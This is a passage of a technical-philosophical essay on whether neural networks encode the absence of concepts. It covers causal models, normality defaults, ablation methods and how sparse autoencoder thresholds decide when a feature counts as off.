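A network trained without any patches also reached 81% on images without patches, and the researchers conclude that their method removes the bias. This seems too strong, because the corrected network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one. Some of this gap might come from the patch disturbing the image, but the researchers don't report how well the network trained without patches does on images with them. Still, the second penalty clearly helped. It also helped when only half of the training images carried the bias and, by a smaller margin, in a transformer.

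Attribution methods can be noisy, and Hesse and colleagues accept that a negative attribution doesn't guarantee an encoded absence. As a check, they added a patch to malignant images that had none. The biased network's "malignant" output fell from −0.06 to −0.73 when they added the patch the same way as in the training data, and to −0.98 when they pasted in an image patch as in the ImageNet experiment. Total negative attribution rose from 927 to 1,469 and 1,502, respectively. The increase supports their reading, but much of the negative attribution was there before they added the patch. In the green-pixel network, by contrast, it rose from 0 to about 10.4 with either method.

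### Words with nothing in the picture

In these experiments the researchers chose which missing concept to test for. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, studied a case where the user's question supplies the concept. They asked LLaVA-v1.5, an open model that answers questions about pictures, yes-or-no questions in which one word either matched the picture or didn't. For example, a question might mention a bed when the dog in the picture is lying in a meadow. Some neurons were more active on a word when the picture didn't show the thing it named.

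The researchers set 900 of these neurons to zero, about 0.25% of the total. Accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "no" fell from 48.0% to 41.5%. Zeroing 900 random neurons instead left it at 48.5%. Doubling the activations of the selected neurons raised accuracy on these questions to 50.5%. Accuracy on the "yes" questions hardly changed. So these neurons contribute to the model's ability to answer "no" correctly, though much of that ability must depend on other parts of the model.

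If putting a bed in the picture lowers such a neuron's activation, as the comparison suggests, the neuron encodes the absence of a bed. Kim and colleagues don't trace the connections, so we can't tell whether a negative weight lowers the activation. But Beebee's objection that there are too many absences applies less to their case than to D, which encodes the absence of every familiar name at once. In LLaVA, the response occurs at a word in the question, so a missing bed matters when somebody asks about a bed, and no neuron need respond to a missing piano that nobody mentioned.

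### Adding a concept, and leaving it out

The definition doesn't need a dictionary, but it still needs a concept, a way of adding it to an input, and a state that counts as not having it. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this. Strictly speaking, they count any family of input patterns with a common effect on a neuron as a concept, even if people can't see what the patterns have in common. This comes close to making the definition trivial, because if all the patterns that lower a neuron's activation count as a concept, the neuron encodes that concept's absence.

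We can leave the concept out of the green-pixel images without changing the rest of the image. To remove a dog from a photograph, we have to put something in its place, perhaps grass, which may also affect the neuron. Adding a dog causes a similar problem because it covers whatever was there. The researchers acknowledge that they can only approximate the intervention in their definition. These choices don't always affect the result, though. The "no green pixel" output fell to −0.11 whichever way they added the pixel.

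But they can matter a lot when a network uses one input to clean up another. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise, x₂ is the noise alone, and a unit computes x₁ − x₂. With a signal of 3 and noise of 2, the unit receives 5 and 2 and returns 3. If we raise x₂ by 2 and leave x₁ unchanged, the unit returns 1, so by the definition it encodes the absence of whatever x₂ measures. But if the noise itself grows by 2, both inputs rise and the unit still returns 3. The unit doesn't use the absence of noise as evidence, and it works equally well when noise is present.

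Statisticians call x₂ a *suppressor variable* because it is independent of what we want to predict but improves the prediction when combined with other variables (*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, 2021). *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a simple problem with two inputs and finds that most of the attribution methods it studies give such a variable non-zero importance. So even a correct negative attribution doesn't show that the network infers anything from an absence.

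The definition doesn't require a missing concept to be informative. In the green-pixel network, red pixels inhibit the output for "green pixel present", although the number of other pixels gives no information about whether there is a green one. Hesse and colleagues count this as an encoded absence of red pixels. Superposition may produce more such cases. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six independent inputs. With twelve hidden units, each input affected only its own output. With fewer units, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, because the network used negative weights to cancel interference. If the inhibition outweighs the excitation, the output formally encodes the absence of an irrelevant input.

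### How much the context and the inhibition requirement help

Hesse and colleagues restrict their claim to an input context, which works well for XOR. The XOR output encodes the absence of one input when the other is on, and its presence when the other is off. Without the restriction, we would seem to contradict ourselves by saying that the same output encodes both.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a stranger case, found by training a sparse autoencoder on the image model DINOv2. Some of the autoencoder's latents, called "Elsewhere" concepts, are active all over a picture of a rabbit except on the rabbit. Masking the rabbit makes the activity disappear. At a given patch of grass, a rabbit elsewhere in the picture raises such a latent's activation, but moving the rabbit onto the patch lowers it. In a picture that contains a rabbit, the latent therefore encodes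 the absence of a rabbit at that patch. The definition can handle this, but only if we replace the concept "rabbit" with the more exact "rabbit at this patch".

The restriction doesn't rule out suppressors, since red pixels inhibit the "green pixel present" output in ordinary contexts. We would need a further condition, for example that the concept's absence makes the output more likely to be correct. The "no green pixel" output meets this condition, and the unit that subtracts noise doesn't. But the condition depends on what the network is supposed to do, and defining absence by inhibition alone was meant to avoid that dependence.

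Requiring inhibition better excludes neurons that merely fail to respond to something. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe neurons with logical formulas. They mark the image regions where a neuron is most active and search for the combination of labelled concepts that best matches those regions. One neuron gets the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which means that it is active on water that isn't blue. It might respond to brown water and be unaffected by blue.

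Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the concepts that such formulas negate, and these had no more effect than random patches. Activations went from 2.53 to 2.51 in VGG19 and stayed at 0.15 in ResNet-50. So a neuron that a concept inhibits differs measurably from one that just isn't active on it. The test may miss some inhibition, since pasting something blue into the corner of an image doesn't turn the river in it blue. But the two kinds of neuron would behave differently whatever names we used, and this is the best reason to think that inhibition marks a real distinction.

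It is less clear that the distinction is about absence. The "no green pixel" output is 0.33 higher without a green pixel than with one. We can say that the absence of green raised the output by 0.33, or that green would have lowered it by 0.33. Both descriptions satisfy the definition, which only compares the two states. We could say that the absence did something on a particular occasion only if we treated the image with the green pixel as the starting point, and the negative weight gives us no reason to do that.

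## The case that absence is relative to a causal model and its defaults

We had to choose a starting point before we could credit the missing green pixel with an effect. Perhaps every causal claim needs such a choice. When we ask what caused something, we have already decided which things could have been different, what they could have been instead, and often which state counts as nothing happening. On this view, "the absence of k caused the network to decline" is true or false only once we have made these choices. The claim still isn't arbitrary, because we can make them well or badly.

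### Variables and equations

A *structural causal model* makes most of these choices explicit. Halpern and Hitchcock's *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2018) explains such models using the example of a forest fire. The variables L, M and F record whether lightning struck, whether an arsonist dropped a match and whether a fire started, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If either lightning or a match is enough, the equation is F = max(L, M). If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, the equation is F = min(L, M).

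As in a computer program, the right side of the equals sign determines the left side, but not the other way round. To *intervene* on a variable is to replace its equation with a value we choose and let the other equations run. If we stop the arsonist, M becomes 0 and F changes accordingly. If we start a fire by some other means, F becomes 1, but this doesn't make lightning strike.

This model has no variable for unattended campfires, so within it no campfire can have caused the fire. Halpern and Hitchcock think there is no "right" choice of variables, though some choices are more appropriate than others. But once we have an appropriate set, they expect there to be an objective fact about which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions.

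Neural networks suit this framework better than forests do. A network already runs as a series of assignments, and researchers can overwrite any number in it and see what happens. For the small network, let us call the constant drive b, so that

D = max(0, b − 2k)

Until now b has always been 1. It makes sense to let b vary, because in Haiku much of the drive came from features that fire on user-assistant conversations, and not every text is such a conversation.

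### What caused this outcome

The equations describe what would happen under various interventions, but we still need a rule for what caused the actual outcome. A simple rule counts A as a cause of B only if B would not have happened without A. This fails when there is a backup cause. In one of Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock's examples, Victoria drinks tea that Paula has poisoned, and Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison takes effect. Without the shot, the poison would have killed Victoria, so the rule wrongly implies that the shot didn't cause her death. Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, therefore apply the test in an altered situation, such as one where Paula adds no poison and Victoria's death does depend on the shot.

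The Halpern–Pearl definition exists in an original, an updated and a modified version, which permit different alterations. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, state all three. The modified version is the simplest. It counts X = x as an *actual cause* of an outcome if

- X did have the value x, and the outcome did occur;
- the outcome disappears if we give X some other value, perhaps while holding some of the other variables at the values they actually had;
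- no smaller part of X = x passes this test (X can be several variables at once).

When the network declines to answer about Michael Batkin, b is 1, k is 0 and D is 1. If we set k to 1 and hold nothing else fixed, D becomes 0, so k = 0 is an actual cause of D = 1. The other two versions give the same result, because any single variable that is a cause under the modified version is also a cause under them. The unrelated feature m is not a cause, since no value of m changes D.

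However, b = 1 is an actual cause as well, because D also becomes 0 if we set b to 0. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a case with the same structure, in which a homeowner is away during hot, dry weather, her neighbour doesn't water her flowers, and they die. The flowers die if there is heat and no watering, just as D is on if there is a drive and no familiar name. The definition counts both the weather and the neighbour's failure to water as causes, whereas philosophers such as Beebee accept only the weather. Halpern and Hitchcock call it the *problem of isomorphism* when two factors, or two whole cases, have the same pattern of dependence but people judge them differently.

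### New names and new variables

Suppose we again replace k with n = 1 − k. The equation becomes D = max(0, b + 2n − 2), and setting n to 0 makes D zero, so n = 1 is an actual cause of D = 1. This is the same verdict as before, because n = 1 is equivalent to k = 0.

The result will be the same for any renaming that gives each old value exactly one new value. The definition refers only to the values that variables actually had and to other values they could have had, and it gives zero no special role. It therefore treats absences and presences alike, which allows absences to be causes. But we can't use it to tell whether a given cause is an absence.

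This is compatible with a theorem in Caltais and colleagues' paper about fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace how small failures combine into the failure of a system. The theorem shows that in a fault tree, a variable with value 0 never causes a later variable to be 1. It holds because fault trees contain only AND and OR, with no negation, so adding a failure can't prevent another one. The theorem has little to do with absence. In the paper's main example, the value 1 for the public means that nobody rang a doorbell, which is clearly an omission. If we recoded the variable so that 1 meant ringing, a 0 could cause the system to fail. In the small network, the negative weight on k acts as negation.

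Unlike renaming, changing a variable's possible values can affect whether it counts as a cause. Suppose the network declines whenever D is above zero, and a researcher's model includes only the values 0 and 0.25 for k. D is then 1 or 0.5, so the network declines either way, and k = 0 is no longer a cause of its declining. If the model also includes k = 1, k = 0 is a cause again. The possible values even affect whether an equation is true. For b = 1, the equation D = 1 − k is correct if k can only be 0 or 1, but at k = 0.25 it gives 0.75 instead of 0.5. In *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, McDonald argues that a causal model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities. This matters for the Haiku experiments, which relied on unusually strong activations, because somebody has to decide whether those belong among the possibilities.

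### The fish doorbell

Adding a variable can also remove a cause. Caltais and colleagues' example comes from Utrecht, where an underwater camera shows fish waiting at a lock. Members of the public can ring an online doorbell when they see fish, and the lock operator can also watch the camera. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act:

lock fails = electricity fails OR (public fails AND operator fails)

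Suppose the electricity fails and the public doesn't ring, but the operator is watching. Under the original definition, the fact that the public didn't ring is an actual cause of the fact that the lock didn't open, because if the electricity worked and the operator weren't watching, whether the lock opened would depend on whether the public rang.

Adding a variable for "no alert arrives", which is 1 if the public and the operator both fail, doesn't change the circumstances in which the lock opens, but the public's failure is no longer a cause. The original definition requires that the lock still fail in the imagined situation when we reset intermediate variables to their actual values. An alert did arrive, because the operator was watching. If we hold this fixed and imagine working electricity, the lock opens whatever the public does.

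Caltais and colleagues regard this sensitivity as a virtue, because an intermediate variable stands for a real event that we could interfere with separately. For example, let e be 1 if a request is forbidden, p be 1 if it contains an unfamiliar name, and o be 1 if it asks for a fact about the person named. For a request for a forged cheque in Michael Batkin's name, e and p are 1 and o is 0. One network might decide whether to decline with a single unit, max(0, 2e + p + o − 1). Another might first compute an intermediate variable, a = max(0, p + o − 1), and then max(0, e + a). Both networks decline the same requests. But the unfamiliar name raises the push towards declining from 1 to 2 in the first network and has no effect in the second, because a is 0 with or without it. The correct causal model includes the intermediate variable only for the second network, so at least here, the verdicts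 differ because the mechanisms differ.

The example also depends on which definition we use. Under the updated and modified versions, the public's failure isn't a cause with or without the extra variable. For fault trees, Caltais and colleagues prove that whether a basic failure counts as a cause under the modified version depends only on which combinations of basic failures make the system fail, not on how the tree is drawn. But they also describe two equivalent trees containing an event that can never affect whether the system fails, and under the updated version this event counts as a cause in one of the trees.

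Even the modified version can give the wrong answer when the variables are badly chosen. Suppose a switch sends a train along the right-hand track rather than the left-hand one, and both tracks lead to the same station. With one variable for the train's route, the route isn't a cause of its arrival. With a separate variable for each track, we can hold "left" at 0, set "right" to 0, and conclude that taking the right-hand track caused the train to arrive, but only by considering a situation where the train is on neither track.

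### Ranking what is normal

Halpern and Hitchcock answer the problem of isomorphism by adding a *normality ordering*, which ranks possible situations by how normal they are. To show that an outcome depends on a cause, we compare the actual situation with an alternative. They also require the alternative to be at least as normal as the actual situation. The ordering also makes causation a matter of degree, so one factor can be more of a cause than another.

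The alternatives that matter for the network's reply about Batkin are removing the drive and making the name familiar. Ranking these alternatives in different ways reproduces four positions that people might take on omissions.

| Position on omissions | Alternative without the drive | Alternative with a familiar name | Causes of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never causes | At least as normal as what happened | Less normal than what happened | The drive |
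| Always causes | At least as normal as what happened | At least as normal as what happened | The drive and the absence of k |
| Secondary causes | More normal than the other alternative | At least as normal as what happened | The drive and, to a lesser degree, the absence of k |
| Causes when a norm is broken | At least as normal as what happened | At least as normal only if the name should have been familiar | The drive and, if a norm was broken, the absence of k |

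Two people can therefore agree on every equation and still disagree about causes. The ordering is useful for explaining such disagreements, but explaining them this way may attribute to people reasons they don't have. In *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, Fischer objects that philosophers who deny causation by omission don't do so because they find absences normal. Failing to breathe is unusual, and failing to help someone whose life is in danger violates a duty, so neither absence is normal. Beebee argued that an absence isn't an event, which doesn't depend on what is normal.

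A further problem arises for networks if we always treat zero as the normal value. Then k = 0 is normal and can't be a cause, whereas n = 1 is abnormal and can. The ordering ranks situations, so renaming a variable doesn't affect it. But if we find the normal situation by looking for zeros, the result depends on how we label the variable. We need another way to decide which state is the default.

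### What could set a feature's default

Halpern and Hitchcock leave open which considerations should determine the ranking. For a network, frequency is an obvious candidate, because we can measure it. Most features are off on most inputs, so being off would count as normal. Frequency gives the same ranking whether we use k or n, since k = 0 and n = 1 occur on exactly the same inputs. If familiar names are rare, the familiar name in the question about Michael Jordan is a cause of the network's answering, but the lack of one in the question about Batkin isn't a cause of its declining. The rule also keeps most of the countless absences that worried Beebee from counting as causes.

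But whether k = 0 is normal depends on which inputs we count. Suppose 5% of all prompts contain a familiar name, but 80% of questions about a named person do. Then k = 0 is normal among all prompts and does not cause the network to decline, but among questions about people it is the exception and becomes a cause. Neither set of inputs seems to be the correct one, though questions about people are more useful for explaining why the network treated Batkin differently from Jordan.

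The default might instead come from what the network was trained to do. If its developers trained it to decline to answer when it doesn't know a person, then k should be 0 for Batkin. If the network declined because it failed to recognise Michael Jordan, k = 0 would be a fault, and the absence would count as a cause. Engineers talk about broken machines in a similar way. But training usually rewards outputs, and may not determine which internal features should be on. This proposal also makes the default depend on the network's history. Two networks with identical weights, trained for different purposes, would behave identically on every input and under every intervention, yet an absence could be a cause in one and not in the other. Someone who wants causation by absence to be a fact about the network as it is now can't accept that.

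Perhaps we can use the units that read a feature to set its default, since they don't depend on history. The default would be the value at which the feature contributes nothing to the next unit. In D = max(0, 1 − 2k), that value is k = 0, and the network declines by default. In D = max(0, 2n − 1), it is n = 0, and the network answers by default. So the same network has opposite defaults depending on which variable we use. We could use whichever one the network actually stores, but this helps only if a stored zero means "none" and isn't just a point on a scale.

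Frequency seems the most promising of these candidates, provided that researchers state which inputs they counted. Others can check the answer it gives, and renaming a feature doesn't change that answer. But using frequency makes "the absence was a cause" partly a claim about the inputs, not only about the network.

### Doing without defaults

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argue in "Cause without Default" (2017) that causal models don't need defaults. Fischer sets out their objections. They think the notion of normality is unclear because it mixes several standards that can conflict. They also suspect that people who blame whoever broke a norm are showing a bias, which a theory of causation should explain away rather than build in. They describe defaults as coming "close to a free parameter", which lets a theorist pick the default that gives the result she wants. For example, she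 can choose whether to set a feature's default by all prompts or only by questions about people.

Blanchard and Schaffer want better models instead of defaults. When flowers die that would have lived if the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, we blame only the gardener. Blanchard and Schaffer explain this by arguing that a model should include only values we are willing to take seriously. Nobody takes seriously the possibility that the Queen would water the flowers, so a good model has no variable for her and doesn't count her failure to water them as a cause.

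Fischer replies that what we take seriously depends on what we find normal. Someone who believes that watering is the Queen's job will build a model that includes the Queen and omits the gardener. The unclear notion of normality then affects the choice of variables, where it is harder to notice. Fischer grants that Blanchard and Schaffer are right about the problem of isomorphism, but he thinks defaults are useful because they let us separate disagreements about norms from disagreements about how the world works.

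Networks seem to support his view. Even if we replace "willing to take seriously" with something measurable, such as the values that occur on real inputs, we still have to choose which inputs to count. If we count only this prompt, k is always 0, because this network never recognises Michael Batkin, and then nothing about k could have been a cause. If we count all questions about which sport a person plays, k = 1 becomes a serious possibility. If we count all questions about people, so does the activation of a feature for Napoleon. Frequency required the same choice of inputs. It is better to make that choice openly, as a default, than to hide it in the list of variables.

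### Whether good variables make it a fact

If some variables are better than others, calling an absence "relative to good variables" may be much the same as calling it "a fact about the network". The philosopher James Woodward defends *interventionism*, the view that a cause is something we could in principle manipulate to change its effect. His first definition of causation was relative to a set of variables. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) recounts that he later removed this relativity from his most general notion of a cause, so that X is a cause of Y if it meets the definition in at least one set of variables. The change preserves the intuition that causal relations are objective, but as the paper's title suggests, some prefer the relative definition. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* also aims for a causal relation that doesn't vary between models, even though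 it makes default and deviant values part of each model, so one can at least aim to combine the two ideas.

Interventionists have also looked for criteria for good variables. We should be able to set each variable without thereby setting the others. This rules out a model of the small network that includes both k and n, because we can't set k to 1 and leave n at 1. It also explains the problem with the two railway tracks. A model of Haiku can include both kinds of feature, because they are separate there. The relationships between good variables should also hold across a wide range of circumstances, and each effect should depend on only a few variables. Once we decide we want causal explanations, which variables meet these criteria depends on the system, not on our tastes.

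Another criterion is that it should be clear what an intervention involves. Dong's *Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice* proposes that an intervention is well defined if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify it. "Make the name familiar" may not meet this standard in a real network. When researchers tried it with Batkin and Haiku guessed a sport, they had made Haiku treat the name as familiar without giving it any information about Batkin. The experiment is good evidence about what stops Haiku from declining, but weaker evidence about what it would have done if it had known of Batkin.

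Some philosophers doubt that such criteria are enough. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that interventionism, as Woodward presented it in 2003, doesn't effectively constrain the choice of variables, so it either can't justify preferring high-level explanations to low-level ones or favours them too strongly. "Familiar name" is a high-level variable compared with the individual numbers in an activation vector, so the objection applies directly. Rice (2025), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, recommends justifying the choice by the limits of the available data and modelling techniques. Interpretability researchers often work within such limits, using whatever latents a sparse autoencoder supplies, which is a reason not to assume that their variables are the best ones.

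One researcher might describe the network with a single variable k, and another with a separate coordinate for every name the network can recognize. Both descriptions can satisfy the criteria reasonably well. The first researcher finds one absence among the causes of the network declining to answer, and the second finds thousands. They agree that recognition would have made the network answer, and they predict the same result for every intervention that both can describe. They disagree only about how many absences were causes, and they can't resolve this with further experiments on the network.

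In real networks, one choice of variables might predict the results of interventions better than another. To test this, two teams could independently choose variables for the same network and then predict the results of interventions that neither had tried before. If one team predicted much worse, we would have reason to reject its variables and its claims about which absences were causes. If both predicted equally well but still identified different absences, we could describe those absences only as relative to good variables.

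## Where zero lies and where "on" begins

So far we have stipulated that k is zero when a name is unfamiliar. To say that a feature was absent in a real network, a researcher needs a zero point, which is the activation vector at which the feature's amount counts as none. She also needs a threshold, because interference keeps most projections from being exactly zero. Unless the network itself determines both, "the feature was off" is partly a fact about her choices, and so is any explanation that relies on it.

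### Measuring from the origin

The obvious zero point is the origin, the activation vector whose entries are all zero. Measured from there, the amount of a feature in an activation vector v is

α = (r · v) / ‖r‖²

where r is the vector that stands for the feature and ‖r‖ is its length. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that this formula treats the origin as a meaningful default without any justification. They give two reasons for doubting that the origin is one. Typical activation vectors are often far from it, and the typical level of most behaviours in a network isn't "none".

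They therefore measure from a reference vector v₀:

α = r · (v − v₀) / ‖r‖²

This is an *affine* function of v, which means a linear function plus a constant. The amount is now zero at v₀. To choose v₀ and r, they average the activation vectors for some inputs that have the property and, separately, for some that don't. The average without the property is v₀, and r is the average with the property minus v₀. An amount of 0 then means "like the average input without the property", and 1 means "like the average input with it".

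Suppose the average without the property is (2, 1) and the average with it is (6, 4). Then r is (4, 3) and ‖r‖² is 25. The vector (4, 2.5) lies halfway between the averages, and the affine formula gives it an amount of 0.5. Measured from the origin, its amount is (16 + 7.5)/25 = 0.94. Even the average input without the property has an amount of 0.44 on that scale. To "remove" the property from such an input, a researcher who measures from the origin would have to push it well past where inputs without the property normally lie.

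In one of the models that Marshall and colleagues tested, setting the component along a direction to zero, measured from the origin, made the output incoherent, whereas resetting it to the class mean did not. So the origin can be a bad stand-in for absence. But the class mean depends on which inputs a researcher chooses to average, so it isn't necessarily the network's own zero.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't measure from the origin either. Its decoder always adds a constant vector, b_dec, so b_dec is its reconstruction when all its latents are off. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) write the encoder so that it first subtracts b_dec from the activation, and they note that SAEs without this step can be rewritten to include it. An SAE has one b_dec for its whole dictionary, learned to improve reconstruction, whereas Marshall and colleagues' method gives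 each property its own reference vector. The two methods can therefore disagree about whether a feature is at zero.

The choice of zero matters more the farther the averages are from the origin. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) compares the errors of SAEs on each concept with the errors of two simple guesses. Always guessing the origin gives an average squared error equal to the average squared length of the concept's vectors, while always guessing the concept's mean gives an error equal to their variance. The first error exceeds the second by the squared length of the mean, so the two guesses are equally good only if the mean is at the origin.

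### Three ways to remove a feature

Researchers often remove a feature to see what changes, which they call *ablation*. The three common ways to do this each imply a different definition of absence. *Zero ablation* sets the feature's amount to zero, measured from the origin, so absence means that the activation vector doesn't extend along the feature's direction. *Mean ablation* sets the amount to its average over some set of inputs, so absence means that the feature is at its usual level. *Resampled ablation* replaces the amount with the one from another input, chosen at random, and repeats this many times, so absence means that the amount carries no information about the current input.

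In the small network, D = max(0, 1 − 2k). Suppose now that k is not zero for every unfamiliar name. Three quarters of unfamiliar names have k = 0 and the rest have k = 0.8, perhaps because they share a first name with several famous people, as Michael Batkin does. The average k for unfamiliar names is then 0.2. Familiar names all have k = 1, and half of the questions are about them. The table shows what happens when we "remove" familiarity from the question about Michael Jordan, for which D is normally 0.

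| Method | New value of k | D |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 1 |
| Mean ablation, unfamiliar names | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mean ablation, all names | 0.6 | 0 |
| Resampled ablation, unfamiliar names | 0 or 0.8 | 1 or 0, on average 0.75 |

Without familiarity, then, the push towards declining is at full strength, at 0.6, or missing altogether, depending on the ablation. The ablations test different conditions, so these results don't conflict. Zero ablation shows what D does when k doesn't inhibit it at all. Mean ablation over unfamiliar names shows what D would do if Jordan were as familiar as the average stranger. The average over all names seems a poor definition of absence here, because half of those names are familiar.

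The zero point also affects how we divide D between a constant drive and inhibition. If we measure familiarity from the average unfamiliar name, its amount is α = (k − 0.2)/0.8, and the equation becomes

D = max(0, 0.6 − 1.6α)

The drive has fallen from 1 to 0.6, although D is the same for every input. A name with k = 0.2 inhibits D by 0.4 in the first equation and not at all in the second. At k = 0, α is −0.25, so we would also need to say what a negative amount of familiarity is. When researchers report that declining is on "by default", the strength of that default depends on where they put zero.

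Mean ablation has another problem in this example: it sets k to 0.2, a value that no actual name has. Resampled ablation uses only values that do occur, but it can combine them in ways that don't. Experiments in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) suggest that networks may react to such combinations. The researchers took activation vectors from ordinary text and shuffled each entry separately among them, so that every number was realistic but the combinations were not. They also made artificial vectors that matched ordinary ones only in their mean and covariance (how much the entries vary, and how they vary together). Ordinary activation vectors usually get somewhat longer as they pass through the layers, whereas both kinds of artificial vector tended to shrink at many layers. At the layers where this test worked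 best, how much a vector grew was enough to distinguish ordinary vectors from artificial ones almost perfectly.

After several more layers, the artificial vectors grew at nearly the normal rate. Finlayson and colleagues think this happens because the network corrects errors by moving unusual activations towards more ordinary ones. If so, the effect of an ablation may include the network's response to an unusual state as well as the loss of the feature. Shuffling every entry is a much larger change than resampling one feature, though, so the response to the latter could be slight.

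A bad zero point can also make a method look better than it is. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Setting the whole residual stream to zero damages the model's predictions, and a common score measures how much of that damage using the SAE's reconstruction instead avoids. Their SAE scored 98.2%, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. Gao and colleagues explain that zeroing the stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They zeroed the whole stream rather than a single feature, but the same problem could arise when researchers use zero ablation to measure a feature's importance.

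### How a latent gets its threshold

Even with an agreed zero point, we still need to know how much of a feature is enough for it to count as on. SAEs answer this with the function σ, which turns pre-activations into the latents' values. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, compare the main designs. Take four latents with pre-activations of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2:

| Function | Values of the latents | A latent is on if its pre-activation is |
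|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0 | above zero |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.9, 0.6, 0, 0 | above the latent's own threshold |
| TopK with K = 1 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | among the K largest |

With a ReLU, a latent is on when its pre-activation exceeds zero, but the pre-activation includes a constant that the SAE learns. If the constant is −0.5, the latent is on only when the rest of the pre-activation exceeds 0.5. The researcher sets the size of the penalty on activity, which influences this constant.

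*JumpReLU* gives each latent its own threshold. When a feature is absent, its latent's pre-activation is usually low, but interference can make it positive, so a ReLU lets through some false positives. A lower constant would remove them, but it would also reduce the latent's value whenever the feature is present. JumpReLU sets pre-activations below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

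Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the thresholds to minimise the reconstruction error plus λ times the number of active latents. On a single input, a tiny change in a threshold almost never changes anything, so they estimate its effect on the average loss from pre-activations that fall close to the threshold. If we raise a threshold slightly, the average loss changes at the rate

(R − λ) × p

Here p measures how often the pre-activation falls at the threshold, and R is how much worse the reconstruction gets on those inputs when the latent turns off. The threshold rises while R is less than λ and stops when they are equal.

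In the simplest case, the latent matches its feature exactly and no other direction overlaps with it. Switching off a latent with pre-activation z then adds z² to the squared error and removes λ, the penalty for an active latent, so the threshold is the square root of λ. With λ = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5, and a feature with an amount of 0.3 is off. If the researcher lowers λ to 0.04, the threshold falls to 0.2, and the same feature is on in the same network with the same input.

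However, p can be zero. If a latent's pre-activations are either clearly high or close to zero, with nothing in between, moving the threshold within the gap changes neither the loss nor which inputs count as on. The researcher's choice of λ then matters much less. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) offers some evidence that latents can be close to zero most of the time without any threshold. It examines a latent for possessive pronouns in an autoencoder that has neither a threshold function nor a sparsity penalty. Of 128,000 sampled values, 99% were smaller than 0.00002, and other latents had roughly the same pattern. Any two thresholds above that value would classify at least 99% of the inputs the same way, but they could differ on the remaining 1%, which includes every input with a substantial value. These latents also multiply projections together, which makes small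 values even smaller, so we shouldn't expect such a clear result from an ordinary SAE.

### Off because others are stronger

*TopK* instead compares latents with one another. Gao and colleagues choose a number K, keep the K largest pre-activations on each token (a word or part of a word), and set the rest to zero. Training minimises only the reconstruction error, since K already fixes how many latents are on.

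Suppose K is 2 and three latents have pre-activations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The third is off. If the second falls to 0.1, the third comes on, although its own pre-activation is still 0.3. So an inactive latent in a TopK SAE may represent a feature whose amount hasn't changed. BatchTopK, a variant, ranks latents across a whole batch of tokens during training, so a latent can be off on one token because of strong latents on another.

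The last latent kept and the first one dropped can be almost equal. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, found a median gap of 0.0001 between them in an SAE that keeps 256 of its 2,048 latents, trained on a single-layer language model. They also trained SAEs with random noise added before the selection. At the lowest noise level they tried, they ran the same token through each SAE twice. Of the latents selected in at least one run, only 29% were selected in both with TopK, against 71% with JumpReLU. JumpReLU's learned thresholds therefore seem less fragile than TopK's rankings, at least in SAEs trained with noise. These results come from one small model and one large value of K, and the gaps would probably be wider with a smaller K.

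Researchers can also change the cut-off after training. Gao and colleagues ran trained TopK SAEs with a different K, or with a fixed threshold. Reconstruction continued to improve when they kept slightly more latents than in training, and got substantially worse when they kept many more. The first latents below the training cut-off therefore carried usable information, even though the SAE had set them to zero. When Gao and colleagues trained an SAE for several values of K at once, it worked well across the whole range, so there is no single K at which its features begin to be present.

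### The yellow shovel

Bolik and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on what it means when a latent goes off. They added up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns, always in the sentence "This is a …", and found that this turned off roughly 20 to 60% of the latents that had been active at the noun. Since a yellow shovel is still a shovel, one might expect "yellow shovel" to keep the latents active at "shovel" and add some for yellow. Instead, more latents went off as more adjectives were added, and the first adjective usually caused the largest drop.

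An SAE can do better than this in principle. When Bolik and colleagues built artificial activation vectors from known features, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the latents for each feature when the researchers added another. Interference may explain part of the loss in real models, since adding random latents' directions to an activation also turned many latents off, but this test didn't reproduce the loss's growth with depth. *Absorption*, where a more specific latent takes over from a general one, doesn't seem to be the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce it lost latents at similar rates.

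They then checked whether the lost latents had been active in earlier layers. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, a small open model, about 60% had been. At the noun, about 80% of these now had pre-activations near zero, and few were clearly negative. "Near zero" means within the latent's own learned threshold of zero, or within 0.1 for SAEs that don't learn one. So most of these latents were off because their pre-activations were too small, rather than because the activation vector pointed strongly the other way.

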